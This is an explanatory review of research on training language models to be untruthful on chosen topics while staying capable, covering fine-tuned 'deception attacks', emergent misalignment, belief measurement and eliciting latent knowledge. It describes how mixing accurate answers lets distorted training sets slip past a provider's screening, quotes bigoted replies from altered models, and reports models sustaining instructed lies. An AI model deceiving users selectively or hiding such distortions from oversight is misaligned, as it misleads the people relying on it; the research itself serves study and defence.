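# Can a language model stay fluent and capable while being systematically untruthful on chosen topics?

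## What topical untruthfulness is and how it is measured

A language model is topically untruthful when it makes false statements about one subject but answers accurately on others. For example, a model might write working code and clear prose and solve school mathematics, but give a false account of one historical event whenever a user asks about it. A user who never asks about that event will find nothing wrong. Researchers want to know whether someone can build such a model without damaging its skills, and whether the distortion also affects its behavior on other subjects.

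Something close to this imagined model already exists. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes free to download. They asked the models about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, one model said the government had always protected and promoted them. On other tries the same model answered correctly, which suggests that training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

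A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A chatbot builds an answer by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a long series of layers alters those numbers, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers can record all of it, but interpreting it is difficult.

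In pretraining, a model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and developers adjust its weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on people's ratings of its answers. Falsehoods can enter at both stages. Pretraining text contains popular errors, which models learn to repeat, and fine-tuning can teach answers that contradict what the model learned earlier. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining, so most attempts to distort a single topic rely on it.

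### False, dishonest, silent or mistaken

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguished three properties that talk of "honest AI" tends to run together. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A model that makes a false statement is either dishonest or deluded. It either represents the truth and asserts something else, or believes the falsehood and reports it honestly. A user who asks about Tiananmen might get the same answer in both cases, but another prompt, or a tool that reads the model's internal activity, may recover the truth only in the first. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard partly because a developer could pass an honesty test by making the model believe a convenient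 falsehood.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that refused every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. To catch this, it grades informativeness separately.

Omission is harder to classify, because an account of June 1989 that leaves out the killings may contain no false sentence and still mislead its reader. Evans and colleagues' narrow definition of truthfulness does not count misleading true statements as violations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, likewise looked only for explicit falsehoods and recorded evasive answers separately. Casademunt and colleagues listed established facts for each question and had another model mark each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. Contradicted facts are evidence of untruthfulness, while missing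 facts may reflect either censorship or a short answer.

Systematic untruthfulness differs from random error in that it clusters on a topic and affects questions the model could otherwise get right. Lin and colleagues report a random error by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14812, when the correct answer is 152,643. The model lacked the skill, and nothing had steered it towards that number. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial models to mislead on one subject. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive only if the original model had answered the same question correctly, which left on average about 97 of every 100 questions. This rule excludes errors from ignorance, but it does not establish that the altered model still represents the right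 answer, so what they call deception is strictly a rate of false answers.

### What researchers mean by a model's belief

Judging a model's honesty requires some account of what it believes. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. In their test, MASK, they ask the model a factual question neutrally three times, add two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They also place the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. If the model then contradicts its neutral answer, they count the response as a lie.

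This procedure can miss topical untruthfulness. A model that has learnt to misdescribe an event whenever anyone asks will also do so under neutral questioning. The two answers will match, and MASK will classify the model as honest but holding an inaccurate belief, unless the indirect questions expose the inconsistency.

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, in a post on work from the summer of 2023, proposed ways around the problem. A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its revealed belief is what its choices imply: a model that recommends a banana over an apple to someone who needs potassium acts as if bananas contain more of it. Its accepted belief is inferred from how its behaviour changes when it is given different information. They fine-tuned models with a judge that gave wrong verdicts only about fruit, then looked for mismatches among the three. When a text described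 apples as low in potassium, one model answered that they were high in it, and when the text described them as high, it answered that they were a poor source. To contradict the text each time, the model had to register what the text contained. The same model was less consistent about the colour of bananas. It stated that they are green and suggested an apple to a father looking for something yellow to paint with his daughter, but it suggested a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow in a still life. These examples are hand-picked, and they leave it unclear which answer, if any, should be called a belief.

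Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, treated belief as a matter of degree. They measured a belief's depth by whether the model uses it in related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model's internal activity represents it as it represents true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein required the internal representation itself to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it produces text. In this literature, "belief" is best read as shorthand for information that a model uses consistently across questions, tasks and challenges, without implying anything about experience.

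Philosophers still disagree about when the word "belief" applies to language models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, explains that he is asking when the word is appropriate, not denying that language models have beliefs at all, as readers have often thought. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare next-token predictor, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does behave, but it cannot walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. He thinks the word fits better as a system gains cameras, tools or a body. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the stronger claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. They argue that this claim confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it, since keeping track of what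 is true may be a good way to predict text.

A more pressing problem for measurement is that a model's apparent beliefs shift with context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself, so its false answers were not lies. In many MASK scenarios, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its character. A mismatch between two answers can therefore come from a lie, a changed belief or role-play. It can also come from a trained reflex, as when a model learns to give wrong answers to any user named Alice.

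A model's degree of belief in a claim can stay steady under ordinary questioning and still give way under sustained pressure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed eight models and their eight successors to give up claims such as 2 + 2 = 4 and the reality of the Moon landings, using only general scepticism and appeals to friendship, with no evidence against the claims. In some conversations models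 reversed or suspended these commitments, though some newer models held out longer.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model at the same time. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers. On open-ended questions, the model then gave the kind of wrong answers it had been trained on, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probability to the right answers. A classifier reading the model's internal activity was less able to distinguish the wrong answers from the truth than before the fine-tuning.

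### Selectivity and leakage

Selectivity is the rate of false answers on the target topic minus the rate on other topics. After Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, it answered falsely 91.80% of the time on target topics and 4.64% of the time on other topics, a selectivity of about 87 percentage points. Selectivity alone can mislead, because it is near zero both for a model that is wrong about everything and for one that is right about everything.

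Leakage is any change the distortion causes outside the target topic. Measuring it requires comparing the distorted model with the original. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, the original model had answered every counted question correctly, so the 4.64% is a rough upper limit on the share of correct answers on other topics that fine-tuning made wrong. Some of those errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

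The change may also affect the model's answers about related facts. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, and then asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries and the cost of maintaining ovens, where a higher temperature would alter the answer. After they taught a model a false law of gravity, it changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This spread makes the model wrong about more than intended, but without it the model may contradict itself a few questions later.

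Leakage can also affect honesty on other topics. A model trained to give false answers about history may start giving them about geography, as if it had been trained to answer falsely in general.

Finally, the distortion can spread beyond factual errors to harmful behaviour, such as harmful advice or abuse. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models they fine-tuned on misleading trivia answers gave more toxic replies to provocative questions, although the trivia contained nothing toxic. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training like this leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

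### The measures and what they miss

Six measures recur in the research:

- MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in words.
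- TruthfulQA asks 817 questions in 38 categories that invite popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens to people who crack their knuckles.
- MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.
- A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a statement is true or false.
- In open-question tests the model answers freely, and a second model grades the answers.

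MMLU and GSM8K measure whether a model keeps its skills, but a good score on them reveals very little about a single topic. MMLU has 14,079 test questions. If 50 of them touch the target topic, a model that switches from answering all 50 correctly to answering all 50 falsely loses 50/14,079 of its score, or about 0.36 of a percentage point. A model at 90% would drop to about 89.6%. The standard error at that score, from the choice of questions alone, is about 0.25 of a point, so a reader comparing the two published totals would have no reason to suspect that the model had become untruthful on the topic.

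The damage is easier to see in subject scores and individual answers. If all 50 questions belonged to one subject with 100 questions, that subject's score would fall by 50 percentage points, and comparing the model's answers before and after would show 50 changes from right to wrong, all in that subject. But these checks help only if the benchmark covers the topic, and it leaves out most historical events.

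A model's behavior can also change with little effect on its general capability scores. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on increasingly wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general capability.

The most direct test is to ask the model open questions about the topic, but the results depend on how accurately the answers are graded. Ren and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement, which is adequate for measuring large effects but poor for small ones. On a censored topic, the grader may also have the same distortion it is supposed to detect. Casademunt and colleagues guarded against this by taking their reference facts from an OpenAI model that answers accurately on these subjects and checking each fact with a Google model.

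## Arguments for and against separating capability from honesty

There are two main reasons to expect a falsehood trained into a model to spread beyond its topic. First, facts constrain one another, so a false answer about one conflicts with true answers about others. Second, a false statement is evidence that its speaker is unreliable, so a model trained to make false statements may learn to answer as an unreliable speaker would on other topics too. On the other hand, a rule that applies to one topic looks easy to learn, people often lie selectively, and a system can store the correct answer and output a different one.

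### Facts that constrain one another

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), the AI theorist and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that lies are hard to isolate because facts leave traces in other facts. If someone lies to a geologist about which beach a pebble came from, the geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough. A liar who knows no geology could not have known what to fake. A lie may also need supporting lies. A man who lies about having been on a business trip has to invent the business. If he says he was in confidential talks with a major client, and his listener offers to phone the man's boss to thank him, he also needs a reason why the boss cannot come to the phone.

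In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that lying about particular facts leads to lying about general laws and then about the rules of reasoning. To argue plausibly that someone designed humans, a creationist would have to lie about the retina, the brain, the proteins and much else. It is easier to lie about the theory of evolution, and then about what scientists mean by a "theory". A language model that had learnt to discount evidence to protect one claim would be less capable, because it would reason worse about other things too.

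Both essays are about people and assume that someone checks what they say. Readers objected that listeners rarely check, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that many lies never escalate. The connections between facts also vary in strength. A geologist among his readers pointed out that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. By the same reasoning, a false birthday for a minor official should be much easier to contain than a false date for a world war.

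The entanglement argument assumes that training penalises a language model for contradicting itself, which is doubtful. If no fine-tuning example asks about a related fact, nothing penalises the model for contradicting itself on that fact. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) asked why a few training steps on one sentence should amount to a rational revision of beliefs, when neither pretraining nor fine-tuning requires a model to absorb news over time. They trained a model from scratch on sentences in which one fact made another likely. For instance, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was probably an architect. When they edited single facts, the model's probabilities for connected facts diverged from those that Bayes' theorem required. Facts that are connected in the world may therefore be only loosely connected in a model's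 weights. This weakens the entanglement argument, but a model that misstates a well-connected fact must still either contradict itself or misstate more facts.

### What a falsehood implies about the speaker

Pretraining text comes from many speakers, and knowing who is speaking helps a model predict what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that accurate speakers resemble one another, for example in formality, so a model can learn a truthful persona and an untruthful one. Training on falsehoods might then switch the model from one persona to the other instead of changing its answers one by one.

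Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalized the argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest predicting what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The developer can train it to say that it may not share them, which is honest, or to give an untruthful answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah predict that training on the untruthful answer will produce a character more willing to lie elsewhere.

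Joshi and colleagues tested their version by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on false answers to four-fifths of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining 164 questions, which shared no facts with the training set, the share of truthful answers fell from 39% to 10%. Training on true answers raised it to 74%. Some of the fall may have another cause, since fine-tuning on correct answers to ordinary trivia questions also lowered the score, to 24%. The false answers covered health, law, history, superstition and other subjects. A speaker who is wrong about all of those is generally unreliable, so the result doesn't show how a model would generalize from false answers about a single subject.

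In a second experiment, the same group trained small models from scratch on equations written by labelled speakers. Each operator had a true and a false reading, so one speaker might write that combining 3 and 2 gives 5, and another that it gives 1. In one version of the data, some speakers were reliable on nearly everything and another was reliable on almost nothing. A model trained on this version extended a new speaker's reliability, or unreliability, to an operator it had never seen that speaker use. In the other version, each established speaker was reliable on only two of the four operators. The model's answers for new speakers then showed no clear pattern, and its answers for the most reliable of them were mostly false.

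The speaker argument depends on what kinds of speakers the pretraining text contains. A company spokesman may be accurate about everything except the company's accidents, and state media may report football scores correctly but protests falsely. The definition of a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covers such speakers, because it lets one persona act differently in different situations.

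Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on the training data. Let G be a speaker who is unreliable about everything and T a speaker who is unreliable only about the target topic. After training data D, the odds between them are

P(G | D) / P(T | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | T)] × [P(G) / P(T)].

If D consists only of falsehoods about the target topic, and both speakers would state them equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay where pretraining left them. If D also includes ten accurate answers on other topics, which T always gives and G gives half the time, that ratio becomes (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. Even if G started out ten times as likely as T, it ends up about a hundred times less likely. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian inference, but the calculation suggests that a modest amount of accurate data could confine the falsehoods to the target topic.

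The argument also holds only if the model can recognise the falsehood. If it has not learned how long a river is, a wrong length in the training data gives it no evidence about the speaker's honesty.

### Cheap rules and selective liars

A model that can answer questions about a topic can already recognise the topic, so to become untruthful about it, the model needs only a rule of the form "if the topic is X, give a false answer". Such a rule doesn't change any other answers, so performance on other tasks doesn't drop. Joshi and colleagues found a possible mechanism in their arithmetic model. Simple classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity just before it answered, whichever speaker it was imitating. They concluded that the model computes both answers and picks one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer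 they pick. However, the arithmetic model had four layers, and its data explicitly named each speaker.

One objection to the simple-rule argument is that "say the false thing" is simpler than "if the question is about this topic, say the false thing", and fits a training set about one topic just as well. Training may therefore not find the narrower rule, even though it exists. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules on one narrow set of bad examples and found none that fitted the examples as well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere. The argument also assumes that topics have clear borders, but it is hard to say whether a question about a boat's fuel is also about the length of the river.

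People can lie selectively, so this is at least possible for a capable mind. In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues asked 42 students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, with a colour on the screen signalling whether to lie. In the group that lied on half the questions throughout, lies initially took about 150 milliseconds longer than true answers and produced about four percentage points more errors. Another group practised lying on one set of questions. Afterwards, their lies took only 24 milliseconds longer than true answers on those questions, but still 180 milliseconds longer on the others. Practice made the rehearsed lies easier but not lying in general, which is roughly what we would expect of a model if the cheap-rule argument is right.

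However, a yes-or-no lie needs no supporting story. According to *When deception becomes easy*, a successful lie can also require suppressing the truth, watching the listener and adapting the story. *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* reports that children's ability to lie is closely related to the development of their executive control, the capacity to hold back one response and choose another. Lying well seems to draw on skill more than it damages it. This evidence doesn't show whether fine-tuning gives a model that kind of control or something cruder.

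### Knowing and reporting

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how a system's reports could differ from what it knows without anyone intending it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence.

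Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the misleading picture, so the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The predictor's forecasts are equally good with either reporter.

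If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. This suggests that a model could become untruthful on particular topics without any explicit rule about topics. If raters reward a false official account of one event and accurate answers on everything else, a model that learns to predict what they will accept will be untruthful only about that event.

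Christiano and colleagues were looking for possible failures and did not estimate how likely this one is. They left open which reporter is simpler to learn. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator has to contain a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, which could grow very large. Their argument also assumes that forecasting well still requires the predictor to track the truth, which ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee. If none of a model's remaining tasks depends on a fact, training creates no pressure to preserve it and no particular pressure to erase it.

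### A river of the wrong length

Suppose a river is 2,000 km long and drops 1,000 m from source to mouth, so its average gradient is 0.5 m per km. Boats cover 100 km a day, so the whole journey takes 20 days. A developer wants a model to say that the river is 1,000 km long, and the model could comply in three ways.

The model could simply repeat the false sentence. When asked for the length, it answers 1,000 km, but it still gives a gradient of 0.5 m per km and a journey of 20 days. A user who multiplies the stated length by the gradient gets a drop of 500 m, half the drop the model gives when asked for it directly.

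The model could revise every consequence, giving a gradient of 1 m per km and a journey of 10 days, but arithmetic alone does not determine which facts should change. The model could also keep the old gradient and lower the source to 500 m, or keep the 20-day journey and make the boats slower. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, for example, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. There is also no clear point at which to stop making changes. Two cities 1,500 km apart along the river no longer fit on it, so the model has to move one of them or bring them closer together, and either change affects the roads and borders nearby.

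The last way is for the model to keep the true figure and convert it when answering. The model represents 2,000 km, halves it, and works out the gradient and the travel time from the halved figure. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction between an author and a character, in which an author who knows that water boils at 100°C can write a character who says 50°C. The model has to convert the figure for every question that depends on the length. If a user asks how much food a crew needs for the whole journey, a model that misses the connection plans for 20 days and reveals the true length, while one that notices it plans for 10. The crew then runs out of food halfway, even though the model's arithmetic is sound.

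| | Consistency | Capability | Internal measurements | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sentence | Poor: length conflicts with gradient and travel time | Unchanged apart from the length itself | Related facts still imply 2,000 km; the trained sentence may look true or false | Little, unless the model infers an unreliable speaker |
| Revise every consequence | Good as far as the revision reaches | Worse on tasks that involve the river; worse generally if rules of reasoning change | 1,000 km looks true | Wide in related facts, little in honesty |
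| Keep the true figure and convert | Good on questions the model recognises as relevant | Skills intact, with extra work on the topic | 2,000 km remains readable | Little in facts, possibly some in honesty |

A perfect converter and a perfect reviser would give the same answers, so no one could tell them apart by asking about the river. Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty when they considered penalising a reporter for inconsistent answers. They hoped that honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent, but suspected that there would always be some way to cheat.

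### Predictions to test

If the speaker argument is right, falsehoods about one topic should spread to others more when they make up the whole training set than when the set also includes accurate answers on other topics. If training finds a narrow rule by default, the accurate answers should make little difference. The speaker argument also predicts that falsehoods the model can recognise will spread more than obscure ones, and that falsehoods will spread less when the prompt openly asks for them, because a false answer is then weak evidence of the speaker's character. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) has since reported that the spread of a trained persona to untrained subjects often follows a regular relationship.

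If entanglement between facts matters, a false claim about a well-connected fact should cause more contradictions, or more changes in the model's answers about related facts, than a false claim about an isolated one. Answers about the most closely related facts should change most. Yudkowsky's stronger version also predicts lower scores on unrelated reasoning tasks, while the argument that a simple rule is enough to produce the false claims predicts no change on MMLU or GSM8K.

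Researchers could use truth probes to tell whether a model has revised its facts or still holds the true ones and converts them into false answers. They would need to train the probes on other subjects and then apply them to the target topic. They could also test this without looking inside the model, by giving it a task that can only be solved with the true length, such as scheduling a boat against recorded arrival times.

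## Experiments that train a model to mislead on one subject

Vaugrante and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart fine-tuned four commercial models to give wrong answers on one subject and right answers on four others. The wrong answers should stay within the first subject if a rule about a single topic is easy to learn, but some should appear in the other four if false answers teach a model to write like an unreliable speaker.

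### Three hundred wrong answers among fifteen hundred

The researchers built five training sets, each with 1,500 short-answer trivia questions, with 300 on each of five subjects (geography, history, science, music and films). In each set, the answers on one subject were misleading and the other 1,200 were correct. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each wrong answer was the same kind of thing as the right one, such as a date for a date or an actor for an actor. The misleading answers gave the Amazon as the river that runs through Egypt, Leonardo DiCaprio as the actor who played Forrest Gump, and 1979 instead of 1975 as the date of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody".

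The group fine-tuned each of the four models on each of the five sets, producing 20 altered models, and asked each one 500 new questions, 100 per subject. None of these questions had appeared in training, so a model that had learnt to get them wrong must have learnt something more general than the individual falsehoods, such as giving wrong answers to geography questions. The rates below cover only the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

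| Model | False answers on the target subject | False answers on other subjects | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% | 61.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% | 87.16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% | 53.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% | 40.93 |

The gap between target and non-target subjects was far too large to be chance for all four models and all five subjects. GPT-4o's 2.98% is roughly 60 wrong answers out of 1,950. The effect on the target subject was incomplete, since GPT-4o still answered about a third of the target questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Flash more than half. The differences between models are weak evidence of which are easier to corrupt, because the training settings also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro went through its training data 25 times, Gemini 1.5 Flash five times and the OpenAI models three times. The group did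 not search for the best settings, so higher rates may be possible.

These results show that a narrow distortion is possible, but not why it stayed narrow. The speaker argument also predicts little spread when every training set includes 1,200 accurate answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model on the 300 misleading answers alone and test it on the other four subjects, or vary the mix of misleading and accurate answers, as others have done by mixing recipes for poisonous fish with safe ones.

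There is some evidence that training on one-sided data has wider effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on matters far from economics. Training on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. However, political opinions tend to be correlated, so a right-leaning answer on taxes is evidence about a speaker's views on immigration, while a wrong answer about a river is much weaker evidence about how the speaker will answer a question on who played Forrest Gump. The difference from the trivia experiment may therefore be due to the subject matter as well as the lack of accurate answers in the training data.

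### Whether skill and fluency survived

The low error rates on other subjects show only that the altered models could still recall trivia. Short trivia questions don't test whether a model can write an essay, debug a program or work through a long calculation.

It is less clear that the models stayed fluent. Vaugrante and colleagues report that the models had overfitted to the terse style of the training answers, and that this might make the attack less effective in practice. Someone used to a chatbot that explains its answers in paragraphs would notice a reply of only "Amazon River". The obvious remedy is to write the training answers, both true and false, in the model's usual style. The group left it to later work to find a way to preserve that style while keeping the deception.

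The group also did not measure how believable the false answers were, though its members read them and judged that they could mislead. Some training examples are much more believable than others, which a count of wrong answers does not show. Few adults would believe that India is the smallest country in the world, but many would believe that a song from 1975 came out in 1979.

The test also did not measure contradictions between subjects. A model trained to be wrong about geography might say that the Amazon runs through Egypt and still explain, in a history answer, how the Nile's floods fed the pharaohs. Each trivia question was independent of the others, so such a conflict would not have affected the score. The training sets taught models to be wrong about a subject but did not contain a connected false account of it. Teaching a model to defend one particular version of events, as a propagandist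 would want, is harder.

### Deception or reflex

Whether these models deceive anyone in the usual sense depends on what they represent while they answer. Smith and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs, so training a model to lie more often may produce only simple deception. They count the password-locked models built by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute as examples of this. In the topic-selective models, the subject of the question might work much like a password, or like the trigger in "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a particular cue appears. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that fine-tuning could instead lead a model to adopt deception as a strategy, but they say showing this would take careful analysis.

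Earlier research found that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe the policy it has learnt, even though no training example states it. Vaugrante and colleagues looked for this ability in their own models and did not find it, so asking the models whether they mislead people would not have exposed them. This result fits the reflex account, since a model that had simply acquired a habit might well be unable to describe it. But a model that was deliberately deceiving might also not disclose its policy, and the group suggests that the training sets may have been too small for self-description to emerge.

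### Subjects where a false answer matters

Trivia is a convenient subject because the answers are short and uncontroversial, but few people would have a reason to corrupt a model's knowledge of films. Vaugrante and colleagues found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service tended to block training sets made up entirely of misleading ideological examples, but accepted the same kind of examples when they were mixed into a larger set of neutral, accurate ones. The accurate answers therefore help an attacker get the distortion past the screening, and may also keep it narrow.

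In a June 2025 revision, Vaugrante and colleagues reported that selective deception also works on high-stakes and ideologically charged subjects. The journal version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on trivia questions being unimportant. A false answer on a high-stakes subject is also more dangerous than one about a film, because the user may act on it.

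Defending against such training is difficult. A company that screens training sets would need to check whether each answer is true, which is much harder than searching for abusive language. Another common defence mixes examples of good behaviour into the data, but the attacker's data already includes 1,200 of these. Vaugrante and colleagues thought that penalising a model during fine-tuning for moving too far from the original was more promising, but did not test it. The penalty would have to prevent a change that leaves more than 95% of the non-target answers intact.

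### Toxic answers after false trivia

The same group also tested whether training a model to mislead makes it more toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions, then gave them 150 provocative prompts, 15 in each of ten categories, and generated ten replies to each prompt. Perspective, a Google classifier, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader would be to find it toxic, and the researchers kept only the highest score for each prompt. The average of these scores rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

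Some of the replies were bigoted. When the researchers asked for a comment on the importance of feminism, the altered Gemini model answered that men are superior to women. When they asked how to address bias against Black people in education, it proposed separate schools. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models inferred wrong norms from wrong facts. The speaker argument predicts something similar, since someone who gets everything wrong may also have repugnant opinions.

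However, these were not the topic-selective models. Their 100 training answers covered mixed trivia and were all misleading, so the data didn't tie the falsehoods to one subject or include accurate answers that would suggest a speaker who was reliable on others. The experiment shows that training on falsehoods alone can affect a model's conduct, but not that a model trained to be wrong only about geography also becomes abusive.

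Because the group kept the most toxic of ten replies, the average scores overstate how toxic a typical reply would be, although the original models went through the same procedure. The classifier also scored the prompt and reply together. If the original models wrote long, polite replies and the altered ones wrote a single line, the provocative prompt would make up more of the text from the altered models and could raise their scores by itself. This may account for part of the rise, but not all of it, because the altered models also wrote bigoted replies. Comparing them with the original models also cannot separate the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of fine-tuning on short answers of any kind.

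### Keeping a lie straight

Users who doubt an answer will often ask again, and a model that then gives the truth exposes its earlier falsehood. Vaugrante and colleagues measured how well five models sustain a falsehood without fine-tuning them. They instructed the models to mislead, to keep track of their false claims and to stay consistent with them. They put the instruction either in the user's first message or in the system prompt, the text an operator uses to set up a chatbot before any user arrives.

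The questions were 200 trivia items, 200 translations and 200 mathematics problems, and the researchers again counted only those that the uninstructed model had answered correctly. If the first answer was false, they gave the model an unrelated task and then returned to the subject. For trivia, they rephrased the original question. For mathematics and translation, another model wrote a follow-up question based on the false answer, which the instructed model could answer consistently only by working back from its earlier claim. The last column below shows the share of all counted questions on which a model told a falsehood and then stuck to it, calculated by multiplying the rates for the three stages.

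| Model | Place of the instruction | First answer false | Follow-up also false | Of those, consistent with the first | Consistent lie, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | System prompt | 70.53% | 91.12% | 75.36% | 48.4% |
| o1 | User's message | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| o1-preview | User's message | 31.17% | 46.63% | 60.24% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 53.00% | 73.14% | 87.61% | 34.0% |
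| GPT-4o | User's message | 41.85% | 81.15% | 87.37% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | System prompt | 79.83% | 7.34% | 47.06% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | User's message | 93.79% | 7.17% | 58.97% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | System prompt | 98.19% | 8.47% | 52.17% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | User's message | 98.92% | 8.04% | 50.00% | 4.0% |

The models that lied most readily were the least likely to keep lying after the interruption. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered falsely almost every time at first, but did so again after the interruption in only about one case in twelve. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, sustained a consistent lie on nearly half the questions when the instruction was in the system prompt, but refused every time when the same instruction came from the user. The group also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left it out of the results because it either refused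 or gave the lie away. In one case it said it would claim that 314 plus 527 is 731, and added that the correct sum was 841.

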